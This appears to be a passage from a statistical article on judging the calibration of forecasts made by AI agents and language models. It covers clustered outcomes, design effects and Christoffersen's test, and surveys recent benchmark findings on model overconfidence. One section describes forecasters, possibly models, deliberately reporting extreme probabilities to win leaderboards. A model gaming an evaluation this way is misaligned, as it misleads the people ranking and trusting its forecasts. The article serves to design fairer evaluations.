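If the tasks were independent, the variance would be *mv*, so the factor in brackets is the variance inflation, which survey statisticians call the design effect. If sessions are independent, the same factor applies to the whole sample. Dividing the number of predictions by this factor gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent predictions that would carry as much information.

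If ρ is 0.3 in the agent's sessions of five tasks, the inflation is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, and the effective sample size is 60/2.2, or about 27. The standard deviation grows by a factor of √2.2, so the *z* statistic for the agent's coverage falls from 2.58 to 1.74, and its two-sided p-value rises from 0.010 to about 0.08. The Wilson interval, recalculated with 27.3 predictions and the same 80% coverage, widens from 68–88% to 62–91% and now includes the claimed 90%. The one-sided p-value is about 0.04, so the record is still some evidence against the claim, but much weaker.

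*Who Gets Named* (Żatuchin, 2026) measured a larger inflation. The study asked four search-connected models to recommend estate agents, car dealers and insurance brokers, and recorded whether each answer named a person. Each model answered each of 120 prompts five times, giving 20 answers per prompt and 2,400 in total. The intraclass correlation within prompts was 0.258, so the inflation was 1 + 19 × 0.258 = 5.9, and the 2,400 answers carried as much information as about 407 independent ones.

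Correcting for clustering changed one of the study's conclusions. For nine prompts that had exact translations, models named a person in 36.7% of answers to the English version and 15.6% of answers to the translation. A test that treated the 360 answers as independent gave a p-value of 0.000007, while the corrected p-value was 0.074. The same arithmetic applies to hits and misses in forecasting, although these outcomes are not forecasts.

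An evaluator has to estimate the inflation from data, since it varies widely between similar designs. In Żatuchin's study it ranged from 2.3 for Polish prompts to 8.9 for Baltic ones, although every prompt had 20 answers. Miller compared standard errors with and without clustering on two reading tests, DROP and RACE-H, that ask several questions about each passage. The clustered standard error was three times the unclustered one on DROP, which means a variance inflation of about 9, but only 10% larger on RACE-H.

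### Four ways to allow for clusters

Suppose the agent's 12 misses fell in its 12 sessions as follows.

| Misses in the session | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sessions | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The usual estimate of ρ compares the variance between sessions with the variance within them, and here it gives 0.30.

*Averages per session.* The simplest method is to reduce each session to one number and analyse those numbers.

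1. Calculate the coverage in each session. Here it is 100% six times, 80% three times, and 60%, 40% and 20% once each.
2. Calculate the mean of the 12 values, 80%, and their standard deviation, 27%.
3. Divide the standard deviation by √12 to get a standard error of 7.8 points.
4. Multiply by 2.20, the value from the *t* distribution for 12 sessions, to get a 95% interval of 80 ± 17, or 63% to 97%.

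This works no matter how strongly the tasks within a session are correlated, because it doesn't treat them as independent observations. If sessions have different numbers of tasks, the mean of the session values gives a task in a short session more weight than a task in a long one, so it may differ from the coverage over all tasks.

*Clustered standard errors.* These give every task the same weight. Let *s* be 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, and let *s̄* be the overall coverage. The evaluator adds up the deviations *s* − *s̄* within each session, squares each session's total, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of tasks:

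SE = (1/*n*) · √( Σ over sessions of (Σ over tasks of (*s* − *s̄*))² ).

The formula adds up the deviations within each session before squaring them, so the standard error is larger when tasks in a session deviate in the same direction. The agent's session totals are +1 six times, 0 three times, and −1, −2 and −3 once each. Their squares add up to 20, so the standard error is √20/60, or 7.5 points, compared with 5.2 if the tasks were independent. To compare two agents on the same tasks, the evaluator can apply the formula to the difference between their losses on each task.

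To resample whole sessions, the evaluator draws 12 sessions at random from the 12 observed, allowing repeats, keeps all five tasks from each, and calculates the coverage. After repeating this thousands of times, the evaluator takes the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the results as the interval, which for the agent is about 65% to 93%. Resampling individual tasks would hide the correlation within sessions. Żatuchin found that this mistake made intervals about a third too narrow. Chandrahas's software library includes a function that resamples whole clusters.

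*Hierarchical models.* These assume that each session has its own coverage rate, drawn from a common distribution. A typical version sets

ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)) = μ + *u*,

where *c* is the coverage in a session, μ is common to all sessions, and *u* is a normally distributed deviation for that session. Software estimates μ and the spread of *u* together. The evaluator can add terms for the type of task, or for questions that recur in several sessions, which the simpler methods cannot easily handle.

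Mandujano Reyes shows that a linear model of this kind gives the same result as clustered standard errors if the correlation is equal in every cluster. If the correlation varies between clusters, the two can disagree, and clustered standard errors are safer because they do not assume equal correlation. Mandujano Reyes also reports that the model failed in one simulation with weak clustering, where the software estimated the spread between clusters as zero and treated the results as independent without any warning.

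#### Too few sessions

All four methods have to estimate how much sessions differ, and 12 sessions is a small sample for that. In the agent's record, the three worst sessions contribute 14 of the 20 units in the clustered standard error. Without the session that had four misses, coverage would be 85% instead of 80%. An approximate 95% confidence interval for ρ runs from 0.07 to 0.63, so the variance inflation could be between 1.3 and 3.5. The two-sided *z* test no longer rejects the 90% claim once ρ exceeds about 0.18, which is within that interval, so we can't tell from these data whether the correction changes the test's result.

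With few clusters, clustered standard errors also tend to be too small. Didenko and colleagues, summarizing work in econometrics, give about 50 clusters as the usual minimum. With 11 to 20 clusters, tests at a nominal 5% level raise a false alarm 8–12% of the time. Resampling has a similar weakness because it cannot produce a session worse than the worst one observed. Using the *t* distribution partly accounts for the small number of sessions, but it assumes that session averages are roughly normal, and the agent's are not because half of them are exactly 100%.

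An evaluator with this few sessions should report the result for several values of ρ. For the agent, the Wilson interval is 68–88% if ρ is 0, 62–91% if it is 0.3 and 57–92% if it is 0.6. Earlier tests of similar agents over many sessions may also provide a better estimate of ρ than the 12 sessions.

### New sessions or more tasks per session

Running more sessions usually improves precision much more than adding tasks to existing ones. With *k* sessions of *m* tasks, the effective sample size is

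*km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

As *m* grows without limit, this approaches *k*/ρ. With 12 sessions and ρ = 0.3, it can never exceed 40.

| Sessions | Tasks per session | Total tasks | Effective sample size if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 60 | 27 |
| 12 | 10 | 120 | 32 |
| 12 | 50 | 600 | 38 |
| 24 | 5 | 120 | 55 |
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 60 |

Doubling the number of sessions doubles the effective sample size, but doubling the tasks in each session raises it by less than a fifth. The extra tasks measure the agent's performance in each session more precisely, but give no information about how the next session might differ.

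Detecting that 90% intervals have only 80% coverage takes 86 independent predictions. If ρ is 0.3 and each session has five tasks, it takes about 190 tasks in 38 sessions. With only 12 sessions, no number of tasks would be enough.

New sessions help this much only if they are independent. Twelve sessions run on one afternoon may all be slowed by the same server, and sessions on one code repository may all be affected by its peculiarities. Spreading sessions over different days and repositories reduces this risk. If sessions on the same day are still correlated, the day is the right cluster.

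### Seven quantities on six days

*Calibration Inversion and Data-Freshness Govern AI Reliability in Indeterminate Domains* (Pandit, Pandit and Pandit, 2026) tested six chatbots in six sessions each between 26 February and 3 March 2026. In every session, the chatbot gave 90% intervals for seven quantities on the following day: the high of the S&P 500 stock index, the low of India's Nifty 50 index, temperatures in Mumbai and Tokyo, the top score in a cricket match, the price of bitcoin and the price of gold. Excluding days without trading or a match left 212 predictions, which the paper describes as independent.

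The predictions are far from independent. All six chatbots predicted the same outcomes, and only about 35 distinct outcomes remain after the exclusions. Several of these are related, because the same news can move shares, bitcoin and gold on the same day. All the outcomes come from a single week, so the test cannot show how the intervals would perform in calmer or more turbulent markets.

Some misses repeat a single mistake. In four of its six sessions, DeepSeek gave a gold price of about $2,880 when the real price was above $5,000, an error the paper attributes to a wrong unit. These four misses provide little evidence about whether DeepSeek's intervals are generally wide enough.

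Each chatbot made about six usable predictions per session. If ρ were 0.3, the inflation would be about 2.5, and the roughly 35 predictions from each chatbot would carry as much information as 14 independent ones. This is still enough to detect gross overconfidence. Gemini's intervals contained the outcome about 30% of the time. Even if each of its six sessions counted as a single prediction, a forecaster with true 90% coverage would capture two or fewer of six outcomes only about 0.1% of the time. But we can't tell from this design whether the best chatbot, Claude, falls short of 90%. Its intervals contained 84% of outcomes, and even assuming independence, the estimated range for its true coverage is about 69% to 93%.

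Shared outcomes do help in comparing the chatbots, because a surprise in the gold price counts against all of them. Żatuchin used the same property by comparing models within each prompt. Spreading the same number of sessions over several months instead of six consecutive days would have given more information about coverage.

### When clustered misses are a fault

Misses can cluster even when the forecaster is accurate. Suppose the test server is slow in one session out of ten, without warning. Every task in a slow session overruns its interval, and every task in the other sessions stays within it. If the agent has to state all five of a session's intervals before starting, each has a 10% chance of missing, as claimed, but all five miss together. The binomial test would reject this accurate agent if three or more of the 12 sessions were slow, which happens 11% of the time, compared with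 a false-alarm rate of 3.4% for independent tasks.

Now suppose the agent states an interval for one task, does the task and learns how long it took before stating the next interval. If the first task was slow, an ideal forecaster would widen its later intervals. Each new interval would then have a 10% chance of missing regardless of earlier results, so misses would be independent. Clustered misses in this design therefore show that the agent did not make proper use of earlier results.

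If a model forecasts a price five days ahead every day, it makes each forecast before the outcomes of the last few are available. Misses on forecasts made fewer than five days apart can therefore cluster even for an ideal forecaster, but misses on forecasts made at least five days apart should not. The evaluator can avoid overlapping forecast periods by testing only every fifth forecast.

#### Christoffersen's test

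Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, observed that most earlier work tested only overall coverage, even when outcomes were clearly more variable at some times than others. Intervals of constant width can contain 90% of daily exchange rates over several years and still miss repeatedly whenever the market is turbulent. His independence test checks whether a miss is more likely just after another miss than after a hit.

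The evaluator puts the results in order and counts how often each result follows each other result. Write *n*₀₁ for the number of times that a hit (0) is followed by a miss (1), and define *n*₀₀, *n*₁₀ and *n*₁₁ in the same way. Suppose the agent had made its 60 predictions one at a time in a single long run, seeing each outcome before the next prediction, with these results:

| | Next task is a hit | Next task is a miss |
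|---|---|---|
| After a hit | *n*₀₀ = 41 | *n*₀₁ = 6 |
| After a miss | *n*₁₀ = 6 | *n*₁₁ = 6 |

The total is 59 because the first task has no predecessor. The test uses three miss rates:

- after a hit, π₀₁ = *n*₀₁/(*n*₀₀ + *n*₀₁) = 6/47, or 13%
- after a miss, π₁₁ = *n*₁₁/(*n*₁₀ + *n*₁₁) = 6/12, or 50%
- overall, π = (*n*₀₁ + *n*₁₁)/59 = 12/59, or 20%.

The statistic is twice the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. It compares how probable the record is with two separate miss rates and with a single one:

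LR = 2 · [*n*₀₀ ln((1 − π₀₁)/(1 − π)) + *n*₀₁ ln(π₀₁/π) + *n*₁₀ ln((1 − π₁₁)/(1 − π)) + *n*₁₁ ln(π₁₁/π)].

Any term with a zero count equals zero. If misses are independent, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Here the statistic is 7.1, which gives a p-value of about 0.008, so the agent's misses cluster more than chance would easily explain.

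This statistic does not depend on whether the overall miss rate is right. To test the miss rate and independence together, the evaluator adds Kupiec's statistic, which was 5.33 for this number of misses. The sum is 12.4, which gives a p-value of about 0.002 under a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. *CHRISTOF* (Weron, 2007) provides software for all three tests. The software assumes that the forecaster computes each interval one step before the outcome, so the independence tests would be misleading for the agent's original sessions, in which it states five intervals at once.

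This test uses only consecutive results, so it may not detect a tendency for misses to recur every third task. It also has little power when misses are rare. With 60 independent 90% intervals, an accurate forecaster will average only 0.6 pairs of consecutive misses, and the chi-squared approximation is poor with counts this small. Instead of relying on that approximation, the evaluator can shuffle the order of the hits and misses thousands of times and count how often the statistic is at least as large as the observed one. If the agent starts some tasks in a fresh session without access to earlier outcomes, the evaluator should leave out the transitions into those tasks.

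### Betting on a shared event

When one event settles many questions, a forecaster can improve its chance of coming first by reporting probabilities it doesn't believe. Suppose 20 questions all depend on an election in which each side has an even chance. An honest forecaster gives every answer 50% and has a Brier score of 0.25 whoever wins. A gambler picks one side and forecasts 0% or 100% on every question as if that side were certain to win. It gets a perfect score of 0 if that side wins and a score of 1 if that side loses. Its expected score is 0.5, twice the honest forecaster's loss, but it beats every honest rival half the time.

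Honest forecasts still give the best expected score, but a leaderboard or prize rewards rank, and a forecaster who wants to rank first benefits from variance. If the 20 questions were unrelated, the same gamble would almost never succeed, because the forecaster would have to guess at least 16 correctly to beat 0.25. Here one election decides all 20, so a single correct guess is enough. The correlation ρ is 1, and the 20 questions carry only as much information as one.

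Paleka and colleagues analyse a milder version in which the shared event only shifts the odds. A hidden fair coin determines whether all the questions have a two-thirds or a one-third chance of resolving yes. The table gives average log losses.

| Forecast on every question | True chance is two thirds | True chance is one third |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| One third | 0.87 | 0.64 |
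| One half (honest) | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Before the coin is tossed, the honest forecaster has the lowest expected loss, since each gambler's expected loss is about 0.75. But with enough questions, one of the gamblers will almost certainly finish first and the honest forecaster second.

This biases leaderboards towards overconfident models. If many models compete and some lean towards each side, one that leaned the right way will be at the top whoever wins, and its score will exaggerate its skill. In the election example, the leader has a score of 0, but its expected loss on the next election is again 0.5. Accidental overconfidence about one party has the same effect as a deliberate gamble.

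People do gamble this way. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who said he had structured his answers to maximize his chance of winning. They consider it unclear whether current language models do the same, since a model's answers to related questions are often inconsistent with one another.

Adding more questions about the same period does not solve the problem, because the same election may affect those too. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasts on several separate periods and varying the forecast dates as well as the outcome dates. If a model makes its forecasts in September 2024, questions that resolve in February and August 2025 both depend on the 2024 election. If it forecasts the August questions in January 2025 instead, the election result is already available to it.

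Suppose a different even-odds event settles all the questions in each period, and a gambler always gives one side a probability of 100%. An honest forecaster who predicts 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25. The gambler's average score is the share of events it gets wrong, so it beats the honest forecaster only if it gets more than three quarters of them right. The chance of this is 50% with one period, 12.5% with three and about 5% with ten. But if 20 models gamble independently over ten periods, there is about a two-thirds chance that at least one beats the honest forecasters. The evaluator should therefore publish each model's score for every period, so that readers can see whether a leader did consistently well or alternated between very good and very bad results.

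## What tests of language models have found

In most tests, language models' intervals contained the true value less often than their stated confidence levels implied. The shortfall varied widely by model and by how the question was asked. When models predicted how their own work would go, their estimates were often far off, so wider intervals would have solved only part of the problem.

### Quantities in the world

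*QuantSightBench* (April 2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 questions with numerical answers. The questions came from news articles and resolved between September 2025 and January 2026. In the main test, models could search a stored collection of about 320,000 articles before answering. No model reached 90% coverage. The table shows eight of the 11.

| Model | Coverage of 90% intervals |
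|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

These results are too far below 90% to be explained by chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro's coverage of 79.1% has a Wilson interval of 76.5% to 81.5%. Some questions may depend on the same events, but even if the 1,000 questions carried only as much information as 200 independent ones, 79.1% would be about five standard deviations below 90%. Gemini's rank above Grok is less certain, because its lead is 2.7 points, with a standard error of about 1.9 points if the results are not paired by question.

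Some of the questions also required little forecasting. Two of the three example questions in the paper had answers that were public by August 2025. One answer was the amount of climate finance that rich countries agreed in November 2024 to provide each year by 2035, and the other was the death toll of an air crash in June 2025. A model can answer such questions from memory or with one search, so coverage on questions that were still open was probably lower than the figures in the table.

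#### Effort, search and the requested level

*QuantSightBench* varied the reasoning setting in a version of the test that supplied a short background text but no search. More reasoning improved coverage for some models.

| Model | Low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
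| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | – | 65.0% |

Only the 7-point gain for Opus 4.5 is clearly larger than random variation between samples of this size. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, also from April 2026, found no overall trend with effort. Four of nine models showed significant effects, but not all in the same direction.

Search helped weaker models such as GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2 most. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 had slightly lower coverage with search (74.6% and 68.0%) than with the background text alone, at any effort setting. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* also found that web search modestly helped weaker models and made already accurate ones worse.

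Models widened their intervals when the prompt requested a higher coverage level, but not by enough. For the three models that *QuantSightBench* tested at 80%, 90% and 95%, the gap between claimed and observed coverage grew with the level. When the prompt named no level, coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 73.6% to 67.0% for Opus 4.6. These lower figures are not evidence of overconfidence, because there was no stated level to meet. The average log interval score for GPT-5.4 also rose from 7.3 to 11.4, but the score's penalty is appropriate only for 90% intervals.

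*QuantSightBench* also reports that models gave wider intervals when their estimates were less accurate, which would mean that they have some idea of which questions are hard. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because the analysis divides both the width and the error by the true value. A question with an unexpectedly small answer therefore gets a large relative width and a large relative error, even if the model's widths contain no information about difficulty. Dividing by the model's own median estimate would avoid this. The breakdown of results by the size of the true value has a related weakness, since it groups questions by outcome.

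Coverage fell much further short in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*. Every interval was supposed to have a 95% chance of containing the true value, but no combination of model and effort setting exceeded 44% coverage. The intervals typically needed to be two to five times as wide. More capable models gave better estimates, but all of them systematically underestimated health statistics.

*OpenEstimate* (2025) found that the distributions six frontier models stated for real-world quantities were about as informative as five random observations. The average of five observations has a standard error of 0.45 standard deviations. Such a forecast is useful to someone with only a handful of measurements but adds almost nothing to several hundred.

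### Narrow intervals and wrong estimates

An interval can miss because it is too narrow or because its centre is far from the truth. The most recent evidence on this comes from *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026), which tested 12 language models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Each task presented an invented story and a dataset generated by a hidden causal model. The language model wrote code to analyse the data, estimated the average effect of one variable on another, and gave a 95% interval. Because the true effect is a fixed number, these are confidence intervals, not prediction intervals.

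In a study by Leban and colleagues, coverage fell short of 95% on both exams. In three quarters of the misses, the interval was centred close to the truth but was too narrow, possibly because the data often contain noisy measurements in place of the real variables. A standard formula gives too narrow an interval if the analyst treats those measurements as exact. The study also included questions about effects that the data could not determine, where the correct response was to decline to answer. Even models that answered nearly every answerable question correctly declined only about half of these.

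Coverage figures for a single model are much less certain than the general pattern. The more realistic exam has only 39 tasks with numerical answers, and only some of those ask for an interval. If a run contained seven 95% intervals, an accurate forecaster would miss at least one 30% of the time, lowering observed coverage to 86% or less. The study's other measures suggest that intervals are a real weakness of Astra. It made the best decisions about which effects the data could determine, but came fourth on the harder exam because of its interval scores. When it repeated 45 tasks ten times, its worst interval was often far worse than its typical one.

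Wider intervals do not always contain more outcomes. In *Predictive Credit*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) asked a model from the DeepSeek V4 family to forecast how a planned change to a machine-learning system would affect its performance. They ran 144 experiments on 24 public datasets and asked for central 80% intervals. They gave the model either a description of the change alone or the description plus an explanation, written by another run of the model, of why the change should work. With the explanation, the intervals were 21% wider on average but contained 49.3% of outcomes, compared with 51.4% without it.

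If the errors were normal and the centres had stayed the same, widening every interval by 21% would have raised coverage to about 60%. The explanations may have moved some estimates further from the truth, or the extra width may have gone to intervals that already contained the outcome. The 2-point drop could easily be chance, since experiments on the same dataset are related. The shortfall from 80% is much clearer and recurred in a separate experiment, where 33 of 59 intervals contained the outcome (Wilson interval 43% to 68%).

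Ning and colleagues also show that repeated forecasts can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. In experiments on predicting whether molecules are toxic, adding an explanation reduced the average difference between two forecasts of the same outcome by 64.5%. An explanation written for a closely related case reduced it by 59.1%. The average error barely changed in either condition.

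*Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh, Kurapath and Melkote, 2026) tested how well eight models could predict the performance of four causal discovery algorithms on 13 datasets. Wrong estimates were the main problem. The predicted ranges contained the true average only 15.9% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 39.4%, while ranges drawn at random reached 36.5%. The prompts did not specify a confidence level for the ranges, so the 15.9% cannot be compared with a stated level.

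Venkatesh and colleagues stress that the models' ranges missed the true averages despite being 8 to 27 times as wide as the confidence intervals for those averages. That comparison exaggerates the ranges' width because each average comes from 100 runs, so a range that correctly described single runs would be about ten times as wide as the confidence interval for the average. The comparison with random ranges has a similar problem, because they cover a third of the scale from 0 to 1 on average. An interval score would have shown whether the models' ranges were better than the random ones or just narrower.

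### Yes-or-no events

*Foresight Arena* collects earlier results from ForecastBench, a benchmark of real-world forecasting questions. The figures are from 2024, so they are only a baseline for current models. "Superforecasters" are people with an exceptional forecasting record.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.096 |
| General public | 0.121 |
| Best model, shown the human crowd's forecast | 0.122 |
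| Best model without it | 0.136 |

*Foresight Arena* (2026) reports these scores, which put the best model of the time close to the public and behind the superforecasters. Without the base-rate comparison used in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), the scores do not show how much any forecaster knew about individual questions. For example, if 14% of the questions had resolved yes, a forecaster who always said 14% would have scored 0.120, as good as the public's score.

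Small studies cannot establish that models match people. *Foresight Arena* cites one in which the combined forecasts of 12 models were statistically indistinguishable from human forecasts on 31 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. If the paired differences in Brier loss had a standard deviation of 0.2, a test of that size would reliably detect only differences of about 0.10 or more, which is larger than the superforecasters' loss. Detecting the gap of 0.026 between the superforecasters and the best model given crowd forecasts would take about 460 questions.

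Beating a prediction market is harder to demonstrate. *Foresight Arena* predicts that the best agents will improve on a busy market's Brier score by only 0.01 to 0.03, because market prices are already close to calibrated. Under the same assumption about the spread, detecting a gain of 0.03 takes about 350 questions, and detecting a gain of 0.01 takes the 3,100 questions calculated earlier.

### Whether the work will succeed

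Real coding agents have overestimated their success by more than the invented agent, which claimed 90% and passed 70%. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that typically require changes to several files. Separate runs of the same model then estimated the chance of success without being able to execute the tests. Some saw the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the work, and others reviewed the finished code.

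| Model | Actual success | Estimate at 25% | At 50% | At 75% | After the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

After the work, the models' average estimates were 34 to 55 percentage points too high. Faulty tests are unlikely to explain this, because for GPT's average of 73% to be right, the tests would have had to reject about half of all correct solutions. Gemini's estimates before the work began were the worst, averaging 99%. A constant forecast of 99% would have a Brier score of 0.76 on these tasks, three times the loss from always forecasting 50%.

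The estimates also separated successes from failures poorly. Before the work began, the chance that a success had a higher estimate than a failure was 62% for GPT, 64% for Claude and 53% for Gemini, where guessing would give 50%. After the work, when the reviewer could see the finished code, the chance was lower for all three (58%, 55% and 51%). With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant.

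Estimates fell as the work progressed, but by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed. An operator who stopped runs when their estimates dropped would therefore have stopped good and bad runs almost equally often.

Before starting work, all three models gave probabilities on the same side of 50% for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. The models' errors were strongly correlated, so predictions from a second and third model added little information.

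Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. With 100 predictions, chance alone can produce an error of around 0.1, so most of the remaining error was not due to chance. The prompt lowered GPT's estimates by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, which improved calibration but made the estimates no better at distinguishing the two. Claude's and Gemini's estimates fell more on failures than on successes, but the difference could be due to chance.

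### How long the work will take

Models' estimates of their own working time can be off by a factor of several. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four older models how many seconds each of 68 tasks would take, then timed the tasks. Single-reply tasks took between 1 and 90 seconds.

| Model | Median ratio of estimated to actual time | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.1 | 0.55 |
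| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 |

These are single estimates, so the errors are in the predicted values rather than in the width of an interval. Qwen's median ratio is the closest to 1, but its estimates were almost unrelated to the actual times. GPT-5's estimates were much too long, but they gave some indication of which tasks would take longer, so a developer could correct them more easily.

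Garikaparthi also tested whether models could tell which of two tasks would take longer. On 11 pairs in which the task labelled harder took less time, GPT-5 chose correctly twice. Garikaparthi concludes that the model relied on apparent difficulty. The result is suggestive at best, because the p-value of 0.033 is from a one-sided test for scores below chance, and GPT-5's score was the most extreme of the four models tested. The other three scored between 45% and 55%.

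In six longer tasks that required tools, estimates of duration made beforehand were wrong by a factor of 5 to 10. When asked afterwards, GPT-4o estimated that tasks lasting ten minutes had taken 30 seconds. For single replies, it had estimated 42 seconds when the average was 8. A model that gives similar estimates regardless of the actual duration would make both errors.

### How many tokens the work will use

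Tokens largely determine what an agent costs to run. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of software problems. Before starting a task, each agent could inspect the code and then had to predict how many tokens it would use. The highest correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, which corresponds to about 15% of the variation between tasks. All eight models predicted too few tokens, and the error was largest for input tokens, which build up as the agent rereads its earlier work.

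This error is the opposite of the one in GPT-5's time estimates, which were too long. The models are therefore not optimistic about everything they do, and a test of one kind of self-prediction does not show what errors to expect in another.

*TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 90% intervals for token use on repeated runs of 48 tasks. It compared the agents' own intervals with those of a statistical model trained on records of earlier runs.

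| | Agents' own intervals | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage before the start | 52.7% | 82.0% |
| Average width | 354,000 tokens | 753,000 tokens |
| Average interval score | 3,335,000 | 1,548,000 |

The agents' intervals were less than half as wide as the trained model's, but their score was more than twice as high. Outcomes fell outside the agents' intervals by an average of about 149,000 tokens, compared with about 40,000 for the trained model, counting hits as zero. These averages are the score minus the width, divided by 20.

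Much of the difference in coverage probably came from the width of the intervals. GPT-5.4's single estimates before starting the software tasks were off by an average of 152,000 tokens, only slightly worse than the trained model's 144,000, so the agent's larger mistake was making its intervals too narrow. Repeated runs of one task share its difficulty, so the effective sample size could be close to 48. Even then, the agents' coverage would clearly be too low, but the trained model's 82% would not be significantly below 90%.

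### Spread between runs of the same task

No forecaster can predict an agent's token use exactly, because the same agent takes different steps each time it attempts a task. Bai and colleagues ran every task four times with each model. The run that used the most tokens used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest on average, and about 30 times as many in extreme cases.

The twofold gap between the highest and lowest of four runs gives a rough minimum width for a calibrated interval. If the logarithm of token use varies normally from run to run, the highest of four runs is on average about 2.06 standard deviations above the lowest. Setting this equal to ln 2 gives a standard deviation of 0.34. A central 90% interval then extends 1.645 × 0.34 on each side of the median on the log scale, so its upper bound is about three times its lower bound. An agent that states a 90% interval of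 400,000 to 600,000 tokens for a typical task therefore claims more precision than is possible before the run.

Repeated runs can also show how predictable success is. Leban and colleagues ran 34 pass-or-fail tasks three times with each model. Astra's results varied between runs on 2 tasks, and those of Qwen 3.6 35B, a smaller open model, varied on 9. For a task with a chance *q* of passing, the lowest possible expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *q*). The estimate of this minimum is 1/3 for a task with mixed results in three runs and 0 for a task with three identical results. Averaged over the 34 tasks, it is about 0.02 for Astra and 0.09 for Qwen. A forecaster who always predicted Qwen's overall pass rate would score about 0.22, so more than half of that loss comes from differences between tasks that a better forecaster could in principle learn to recognize.

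### How people compare

People's intervals are often too narrow as well. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, collected more than 13,300 forecasts of stock-market returns from senior finance executives over ten years. Their 80% intervals contained the actual return only 36% of the time. The executives all predicted the same few dozen returns, so a few bad years such as 2008 strongly affected this figure. The Denver weather forecasters did far better, with 73.5% coverage from their 75% intervals, but they saw the outcome of every forecast within a day or so. The best models in *QuantSightBench* fell between these groups, 11 to 15 points short of their claimed level. The people and the models answered different questions, so the figures do not show which would do better on a given task.

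### Proposed explanations

One explanation is that models imitate how people express confidence. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues, without reporting an experiment of its own, that a model learns from text how people talk about certainty, but not how often they are right when they do. GPT-5's time estimates fit this explanation, since the model predicted durations typical of human work for tasks it finished in seconds.

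The form of the answer also affects how overconfident a model appears. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have expressed uncertainty. The model expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could decline to answer and 80% when it had to choose a number. If other models behave similarly, tests that require numerical answers may partly measure a tendency to choose the top of the scale.

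Another possible cause of overconfidence is that models are more confident in answers presented as their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, researchers asked models for a separate confidence in each of four options. Only one option could be right, so the total should not have exceeded 100%. It ranged from 198% to 315% when the prompt presented the answers as the model's own, and from 135% to 243% when it attributed them to the user. Presenting answers as the model's own therefore increased overconfidence but did not account for all of it. Kaddour and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by having models review one another's code. GPT's estimates were 23 points higher for its own code, while Gemini's were 19 points higher for GPT's code, and the estimates were overconfident for every combination of reviewer and code author.

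Kaddour and colleagues suggest that finished work can mislead a reviewer by looking plausible. In one task, the estimated chance of success before the work was 45%, because the agent might not know the exact name of a browser setting. The reviewer who saw the finished code estimated 82%, but the code failed. Discrimination was also slightly lower after the work than before it, which fits this explanation but could be due to chance.

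A model sometimes lacks the information needed for a good prediction. For example, the time to write a reply depends on the hardware, the number of other users and the network speed, none of which appear in the prompt. Garikaparthi considers this the main reason for the poor time estimates. Missing information is a weaker explanation for the token results, since token use depends much less on hardware.

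Longer reasoning does not seem to cause the overconfidence. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, models that gave extended reasoning were about as overconfident as those that did not.

### Good calibration and underconfidence

Some models have been well calibrated when given relevant data. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) asked five models to estimate how often an AI agent would succeed on each of three cybersecurity benchmarks, given descriptions of the other agents and their success rates. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimated and actual rates was at least 0.91 on every benchmark, and calibration errors were between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points.

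This was easier than predicting success on a single problem, because the base rate can be inferred from the other agents' results and random variation largely cancels out over many problems. The models may also have seen some of the published results in training. Still, the contrast with Kaddour and colleagues' study is large. Their agents received no record of past results. An agent that had known its own base rate could have avoided most of the error by reporting that rate every time.

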